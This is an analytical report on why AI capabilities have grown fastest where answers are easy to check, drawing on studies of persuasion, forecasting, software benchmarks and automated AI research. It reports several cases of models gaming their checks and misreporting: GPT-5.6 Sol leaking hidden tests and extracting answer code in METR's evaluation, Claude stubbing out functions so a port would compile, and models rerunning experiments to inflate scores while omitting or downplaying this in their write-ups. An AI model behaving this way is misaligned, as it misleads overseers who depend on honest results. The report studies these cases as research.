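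The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a debater moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and talking to an AI moved them 4.6 points more than that. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers.

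Hackenburg and colleagues also tested where the AI's advantage came from. The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and only tied with debaters who had trained for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI. So AI wins by supplying more information, but persuasion is still one of its strongest skills, because it tied with specially coached champions.

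Training may have indirectly rewarded persuasion all along. A developer could reward it directly, since the change on a 0–100 scale is easy to record, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the developers of the tested models did so. The reward more likely came from the older training on human preferences, because people choosing between two answers tend to favor the more convincing one. Exploiting that tendency would be reward hacking on most tasks, but not in persuasion, where the task is to convince the judge.

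This explanation is speculative. If it is right, a skill can develop quickly without an exact check, as long as human approval happens to reward it. Models' persuasiveness would also be weak evidence of how well they judge what is true or wise.

### Forecasting

Forecasting also seems to require judgment, and AI systems have caught up quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that models might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions.

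On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, ahead of nearly all the human entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

The cup isn't a contest against the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to stringent contests. It also explains that an AI can win without better judgment because it can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a person a week, which lets it replace intuitive guesses with historical data. Speed was also the AI's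 main advantage over the debaters.

Forecasting is easier to check than persuasion because the outcome eventually becomes known. Developers can avoid the wait by giving a system only the information available before a past event, asking for a forecast, and comparing it with what happened. They can then change the system's instructions and repeat the test with its memory wiped. This makes forecasting resettable and rewardable, in Karpathy's terms. It is better described as a checkable domain, although people used to think it was purely a matter of judgment.

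Some forecasts remain hard to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody can score the answer if the Democrats lose, and even if they win, we don't know what would have happened otherwise.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. This result is consistent with a skew toward checkable questions, but the systems also seemed to misunderstand the questions, which might fully explain it. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to make conditional questions checkable. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes.

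### Skills without a benchmark

Researchers could measure how good AI was at persuasion and forecasting only after someone found a way to score them, and nobody has done this for many other skills. Benchmarks are easiest to build where answers are easy to check. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Published results could therefore show rapid progress on almost every skill they cover even if many other skills had barely improved.

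Combined scores can hide uneven progress across subjects. If an index averages nine tests of checkable skills and one of fiction, and the nine each rise by 20 points while fiction rises by 2, the index rises by 18.2, which looks like general progress. Separate indices for each subject would help, but those in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cover software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, which are all largely checkable. Epoch AI also scales each of these indices to its general index, so they can show that one model is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest, but not that models in general are better at mathematics than at another subject.

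Models that are good at one subject are usually good at others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the median correlation between models' rankings is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. This is evidence against extreme specialization by individual models. But rankings compare models only with each other, so the correlations would be just as high if every model were poor at writing. Epoch adds that including models from several years raises the correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything.

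Models might be getting better at nursing advice or negotiation without a benchmark to show it, so the bias doesn't prove that unmeasured skills are improving slowly. Adding AI judges isn't a complete solution, because a model can learn to score well with judges like those used in its training.

### Whether every skill follows the same curve

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company could measure "has so far followed the same curve", including less precise ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. If that held generally, training on checkable answers would have produced little skew, or the skew would be shrinking.

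Both of Anthropic's examples come mainly from software. For the open-ended tasks, a Claude model judged whether a Claude coding agent had succeeded. Many of these tasks lacked a clear specification, so they are broader than a programming exam, but the finished code still usually either works or doesn't. The claim also covers only what Anthropic can measure, and the selection problem is worst there. The same publication reports large gaps in choosing goals, and its data on research judgment, though encouraging, are too narrow to establish a common trend.

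Ord argued the opposite in an interview recorded on July 2. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes his view that the recent leaps are concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards. He argues that an AI learning to run a café by the same trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord says there is little theory of how a system would become superhuman at skills like this.

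Anthropic suggests in a publication that research taste may be another ability that AI systems fail at for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Models learned to explain jokes without a verifier, which is a fair reason not to call a skill unreachable. But people often explain jokes in writing, so a model can learn a lot about it from pretraining, while much of what a café owner learns from losing money is never written down.

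Ord's café example is too strong if it implies that practice must happen in the real world, because a simulation can provide thousands of attempts and skills can transfer from other work. But models still do poorly at Vending-Bench 2, which is itself a simulation. The evidence supports Ord on whole jobs and long-term strategy, and Anthropic on well-specified tasks, where GDPval shows rapid progress in work far outside coding.

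### Other explanations for the lead in mathematics and coding

The amount of pretraining text, rather than checkability, may explain which subjects models were good at by 2024, but it doesn't explain why they then improved more at mathematics than at writing. Pretraining data include a great deal of mathematics and code, which probably gave models a head start in both, as Cheng and colleagues suggested. But the internet contains even more stories, essays and opinions, and reasoning models barely improved at fiction.

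Demand can't fully explain why models advanced faster in some subjects than in others. Customers pay well for coding because programmers are expensive, which Wiblin describes as one of the main reasons companies concentrate on it. But managers are also highly paid, and mathematics advanced at least as fast as code even though few customers need help with olympiad problems. Epoch AI suggests that developers work on mathematics partly because people find success in it impressive.

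AI companies also want coding models for their own research, and their priorities affect the results. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models have consistently been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general capability would suggest, though the mathematics gap has narrowed in recent versions. Both subjects have excellent checks, so something else must explain the difference, most plausibly what the company chose to train its models on.

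Weak perception explains some of the areas of slow progress, such as clicking on the right part of a screen and perhaps identifying where a photo was taken. It can't explain weaknesses in fiction or business strategy, which models can do entirely in text. Reasoning models also did notably better on VPCT, another test that requires understanding images.

Among these explanations, only ease of checking accounts for both the commercially valuable subject and the one with few customers. It also influences the others. Wiblin's first reason for companies' focus on coding is that plentiful feedback makes training work well there. Ease of checking also attracts investment, which pays for more practice problems and better tests. It is therefore impossible to tell from released models alone how much of the lead each cause produced. If a company spent as much on training models to write fiction, it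 might find that part of the gap came only from a lack of investment.

The timing also complicates the case against RLVR. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the general index begins to accelerate in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and METR's time horizon begins to accelerate in October. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the start of the faster METR trend to around February or March and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on it. These dates are imprecise because they depend on a few releases. But if the earlier ones are right, something besides reasoning models was already speeding up progress before o1-preview.

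## Measurements within software: what tests check and what they miss

Comparing different qualities of software shows the effect of good checks more clearly than comparing mathematics with fiction, or coding with running a café, because those pairs also differ in training text and customer demand. Tests can show that a program runs correctly, but not that another programmer could maintain it or that it does what the customer wanted. Customers want all of these qualities, and models learned about them from roughly the same body of text. If models do much better on the tested qualities, differences in text and demand are unlikely to explain the gap.

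### Changes that pass the tests but aren't ready to use

In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. METR gave the tasks to an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then checked its changes with tests that the original programmers had written and the agent hadn't seen. The changes passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

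METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that the projects could have used as delivered. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. One of the four didn't do its main job correctly, which the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time it took to do the whole task.

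The 11 changes that failed the tests had these other faults about as often as the changes that passed. In this tiny sample, passing was almost no guide to the qualities that the tests didn't cover. A program called a linter can check much of a change's formatting in seconds, so some untested qualities may lag because nobody rewarded them, even though they could be checked.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and METR's reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), did use maintainers. It was based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects, where a model's score is the share of its fixes that pass tests it can't see. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest from late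 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each fix.

They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge into the project's code.

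The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The fixes improved in these respects over time. Claude 4 Opus had fewer outright failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more working fixes with poor code, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic can both train on tests, so the difference between their models probably comes from other choices.

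If training on tests causes the gap, the gap should widen as developers do more of this training. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the trend weak evidence. The size of the gap is much better established, but each model had only one attempt and no feedback. A person can usually revise a fix after a review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

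### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

The tests behind these scores also give some wrong results for the qualities they are supposed to check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 problems (59.4%).

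The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the fix. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct function with another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description includes only one.

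These flaws make models look worse than they are, but memorized answers make them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

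METR's maintainers had found fewer cases of tests being too strict. They looked at fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model struggled with, and its engineers judged whether the tests would reject a good fix, while METR counted cases in which the tests had actually rejected one.

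OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

A model that solved every sound task would score only 70% on those tasks alone, so reaching that 80.3% required passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes. The human reviewers thought that tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying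 solutions from the projects' histories.

Outsiders can't see which tests developers use in training, but tests collected from real projects in the same way would have the same kinds of flaws. As with other verifiers, lenient tests would do more harm, because they would reward a model for unfinished work.

### Cheating on software tests

A model can also look for ways to pass tests without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

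The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, counting it as a success assumes it could have, and nobody knows which is right for a given task. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it concluded from other evidence that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software.

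The theory predicts this kind of cheating from a model that is good at finding gaps in the tests it trains on. Reward hacking during training is the most plausible explanation, but METR's evaluation doesn't establish it. METR didn't examine how OpenAI trained Sol, and it believes that the instructions and wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats.

### Tasks that a model can check for itself

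Tests can also help a model while it works, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed out in April 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He considers software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and a narrower group of these that also require few ideas that aren't already on the internet. A typical example is writing a faster replacement for an existing program.

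Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon on this narrower group is about 20 times longer than on METR's test suite, and he thinks a factor of well over 100 is plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. At a factor of 20, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on these tasks. As of March 1, he put the horizon of public models on these tasks between a month and several years. He thinks the horizon on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

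These figures are for a 50% success rate. Greenblatt expects models to succeed 90% of the time only on far shorter tasks, more like hours or days long. He also notes that the 50% mostly reflects differences between tasks. A model will reliably complete some month-long tasks and reliably fail others, so running the same task again usually won't change the result.

He attributes the long horizons to the way the agents use tests. The model writes a set of tests, changes its program, runs the tests, and keeps fixing whatever fails. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they ruin the project. This works best when the tests take little time or compute to run and the model can improve the program in small steps.

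Suppose each step of a project has a 2% chance of a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success over 100 steps is 0.98^100, or 13%, and it falls below 50% after 34 steps. If tests reveal 95% of the mistakes and the model fixes all of those, the chance of an uncorrected mistake drops to 0.1% per step. The chance of success over 100 steps then rises to 90%, and it stays above 50% for about 690 steps. The 50% horizon is 20 times longer, even though the model makes mistakes at the same rate. Real mistakes vary in how much damage they do, so the match with Greenblatt's estimate is a coincidence.

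An easy check helps the developer train the model and choose between versions of it, and later helps the model do the task when someone uses it. Greenblatt separates tasks that the model can easily check for itself from tasks that only the trainer can check, for example with a hidden answer key. He thinks models are much better at the first kind than the second, and that the gap between the second kind and tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If so, most of the advantage on checkable tasks comes from models using the check as they work, and RLVR's direct contribution could be fairly modest.

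His evidence includes a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, as well as his own trials. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then set up agents to work on two software projects that he thinks would take 3 to 30 years of human labor. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result came close to a large commercial program or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its type.

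The code quality was low in both projects, though he has since found ways to improve it. The agents often set poor priorities and tended to declare the work finished before trying harder improvements, so he had to tell them to continue. On an AI research task whose existing solution was already well optimized, they made at most about a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

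These trials are informative but hard to verify, because Greenblatt didn't name the projects and judged the results himself. His factor of 20 is an informed estimate rather than a measurement. However, the results went against his own earlier prediction, which counts in his favor.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a public benchmark of this kind. Meta released the original ProgramBench in May 2026, with 200 programs for an agent to rebuild. The agent can't see a program's source code, but it can read the manual and run the program, so it can compare its own version with the original at any time. Four leading models spent 23% to 34% of their actions studying the original in this way. Vetto, which builds such tasks, also recommends them for RLVR because the many tests give partial credit. Rebuilding programs is thus easy to check both in training and in use. Vetto also found problems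 in the original tests, including some that counted the same behavior more than once.

### Whether such tasks are long or just easy to divide

One reply to Greenblatt is that these tasks are also unusually easy to split up and delegate. A company could rebuild a program that already has tests by using a long series of programmers who each work on it for only a few days. Each one could pick a failing test, study how the original program behaves, write the missing piece, and run all the tests to make sure nothing else broke. Together they could finish a project that would take one person a year. On this view, a model that completes the project may have shown that it can do a few days of work, many times over.

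The reply also predicts that a crowd of short-term programmers would make many mistakes in areas the tests didn't cover, and that their code would be hard to maintain. Greenblatt's agents had similar weaknesses. He broadly accepted the argument and agreed that the horizon, measured this way, might be only a few days. But he added that a few days would then be worth much more, because it would be enough for some very large projects.

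Ease of checking and ease of division are hard to separate, because good tests let a newcomer change one part safely without understanding the rest. Studying long projects that have good tests but don't divide well would help. Greenblatt says that software with complicated algorithms, or with many parts running at the same time, is much harder to build in small steps, which suggests that tests alone aren't enough.

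### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026.

The project had excellent tests from the start. They were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. On one platform, they made about 1.39 million separate checks. The old version also showed what the new one was supposed to do, and working that out is often the hardest part of a software project.

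Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, the models wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's system divided among 64 copies of Claude. Once the code compiled, they worked on the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

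In addition to the tests, two other copies of Claude reviewed each change and looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the author's reasoning. They caught serious memory bugs in code that compiled without errors. Sumner also monitored the work for most of the 11 days. At one stage, Claude had replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, so the code compiled even though those functions hadn't been translated. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop such workarounds.

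Even so, the new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all of which Bun's developers have fixed. One came from a check that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust removes that code from the version users get. The removed code updated a list that Bun needed to refresh web pages during development, so the feature worked for Bun's programmers but broke for some users. In another case, Claude had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

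The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He has an interest in a good result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But anyone can inspect the code, and Anthropic has used the new version in its Claude Code product since June.

The port is strong evidence of what models can do with good tests, but weaker evidence of how well they design software. Claude kept the old structure, so anyone who understood the Zig version could follow the Rust version. People had already made most of the decisions that affect how easy the program is to maintain. A team building a new product has no finished version to compare with, and somebody has to decide what the tests should require.

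### How much of the gap comes from training

The maintainers' reviews are good evidence of a gap within a single subject, software, and neither a shortage of code to learn from nor a lack of customers explains that gap well. The reviews are weaker evidence of its cause. The models had no chance to revise their fixes, and they may have written them to pass hidden tests because the task seemed to require it. They also learned from a lot of untidy code that works.

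The evidence from Greenblatt and Bun suggests that using tests during the work is another cause. But this isn't fully separate from training, because a model has to know how to read an error message, find the fault and avoid breaking something else, and practice on tasks with tests is an obvious way to learn that. So RLVR may explain part of the advantage that appears only when a model can run tests.

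An experiment could separate these effects, though none of the studies above ran it. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, rewarding one for passing tests and the other according to a reviewer's judgment of the whole change. Each copy would then do new tasks, half of them with tests it could run. Maintainers would review the code without knowing which copy wrote it. If the two copies did about equally well and both improved greatly with tests, most of the advantage would come from using tests during the work. If the test-trained copy wrote code that ran but that maintainers rejected, the reward would be the cause.

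It is also unclear whether the untested qualities will catch up. METR suggested in 2025 that this depends on how well AI judges can stand in for tests, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's better code shows that progress is possible. Greenblatt is more pessimistic about what programmers call taste, which is good judgment where the right choice isn't obvious. He thinks taste improves much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks, and limits code quality even when the task is well specified. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mainly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same subject, and doesn't transfer well. He guesses pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If that is right, AI trained on tests will keep learning to write working programs before it learns to write ones people want to maintain.

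## Reports and tests of AI research: where coding skill speeds it up

The first reason for calling the skew unfavorable is that AI systems that become good at programming before they learn other skills may speed up AI research. More powerful systems would then arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. The strength of this argument depends on how much of AI research is programming and on what happens to the rest of the work once programming gets faster.

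### Which steps are cheap to check

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new way of choosing practice problems would make training more efficient. She has to decide whether the question is worth her time, design an experiment that could answer it, write and run the code, and interpret the results.

| Step | How someone could check it | What the check costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Compare it with what she would have found by working on something else | Nobody can run the comparison |
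| Designing the experiment | Ask experienced researchers, or see whether the result holds up | Days to months, and the researchers may disagree |
| Writing the code | Compare its output with that of slow code known to be right | Minutes, at small scale |
| Running the experiment | See whether the job finishes and the numbers look normal | Little, though the run itself may be expensive |
| Interpreting the results | Repeat the experiment at a larger scale | Up to a full training run |

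In his April 2026 post, Greenblatt breaks down the work at AI companies in a similar way. He counts writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification as easy to check with few resources. He says the same of well-specified internal tools, and of small experiments on prompts or agent software if there is a good benchmark that takes few resources to run.

Some programming is much harder to check. Confirming that a change made a full-scale training run more efficient, for example, takes expensive runs, and a change that saves time can also alter what the model learns. Greenblatt is unsure about collecting data and about building reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and checks that models practice on. It isn't easy to tell whether an environment is sound, and he doesn't know how much harm it would do if a large share were flawed. Producing new verifiers may therefore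 be hard to automate.

Greenblatt thinks most machine-learning research at AI companies needs either expensive tests or good judgment about ideas, experiments and results. He therefore expects strong coding skill to speed up research moderately before companies quickly run into another limit. But he isn't confident, and companies may find ways to turn more of their research into easily checked tasks. Much current progress also comes from fairly uninteresting research, so an AI that worked like a very fast engineer with mediocre research judgment could still help a lot.

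An AI that learned more from each expensive experiment than the best human researchers do would speed up research enormously. Greenblatt equates this ability with research taste and thinks it is at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic itself collected much of the public data on AI research inside a company. It has a commercial interest in looking advanced, though it also publishes caveats that weaken its numbers.

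The largest gain is on a task with an exact check. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training. Comparisons between models and with people are more informative because the task is the same for all of them.

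Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

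There is much less evidence on research judgment. Anthropic looked through sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

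A choice that turned out badly is easier to beat than a good one. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Assuming win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win most comparisons overall only if researchers were taking a detour at more than 68% of such moments. Still, the models all faced the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of improvement, unless the judge merely prefers the style of newer models.

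The most widely reported figure is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic introduced this index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

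Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also measures delegation rather than speed, and delegating a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily get it done sooner, particularly if it needs careful checking.

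### Research questions without an answer key

At Anthropic, people still choose most of the problems and judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have to make those judgments themselves. Their questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data has drifted too far from the kind of data a model was built for.

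The papers' authors wrote down the question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to GPUs, the chips that run AI experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original authors would review that paper.

The agents did all of the engineering. They fixed problems with rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People repaired a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Of the 11 project collaborators who gave predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

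The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents did badly once those ideas failed. In the project on drifting data, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again with a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

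A separate copy of the model also reviewed the drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A reliable reviewer of this kind could supply a training reward, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether this one would have recognized a good paper.

Research quality is far from checkable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Language models can be poor judges too. In *MLRC-Bench*, a test based on seven machine-learning competitions, their ratings of how innovative a method was didn't match how well it performed.

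Two questions are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and nearly all the same failures appeared when the team repeated the project on drifting data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it tried any candidate solution on a larger scale. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what that model can do in frontier AI research.

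### Inventing a method that people had already found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026 and which sets a problem with a measurable result. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Human researchers had already done this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and after Epoch adjusted for that the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique achieved no gain.

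The models could measure how well each idea worked, so the lack of a check can't explain this result. But each measurement required a training run, which kept them from making the thousands of quick corrections they can make in software with fast tests. This supports Greenblatt's point that a check has to be easy to run as well as accurate.

The scores also led to what was probably reward hacking. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If the results have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A researcher who delegates work to such a model has to check all of it, which uses up some of the time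 saved. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, perhaps because their agents had no single number to inflate.

Epoch also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in pretraining. Astra searched the supplied code for the method's name and got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, even though both could start from the right idea. Models therefore seem to have trouble carrying out research ideas, not only coming up with them, at least when every attempt is expensive. The idea that AI can handle the implementation while people supply the research taste overstates how good models are at implementation.

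InnovationEval covers one discovery so far, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on it than models would have a year earlier. The newest models still fall short at Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

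### How much faster the whole project gets

Suppose programming takes up 60% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, while the other 40% doesn't change. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 60/10 + 40 = 46 days, so the whole is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the programming took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days, a factor of 2.5. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

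overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as human review became a bottleneck when Claude wrote more code. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. It estimates that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users.

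The unchanged work takes up 87% of the 46-day project. If better judgment made that work 1.5 times faster, the original 100-day project would take 87 days, a speed-up of 1.15, while the 46-day project would take 33 days, a speed-up of 1.4. Small improvements in research taste could therefore matter more after coding has sped up than before.

How much coding skill speeds up AI research depends heavily on how much of the work stays slow. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If 5% of the work took as long as before and the rest became ten times faster, the whole would be 6.9 times faster. But experiments also take time to run, and better programming shortens that time only if it makes the experiments more efficient.

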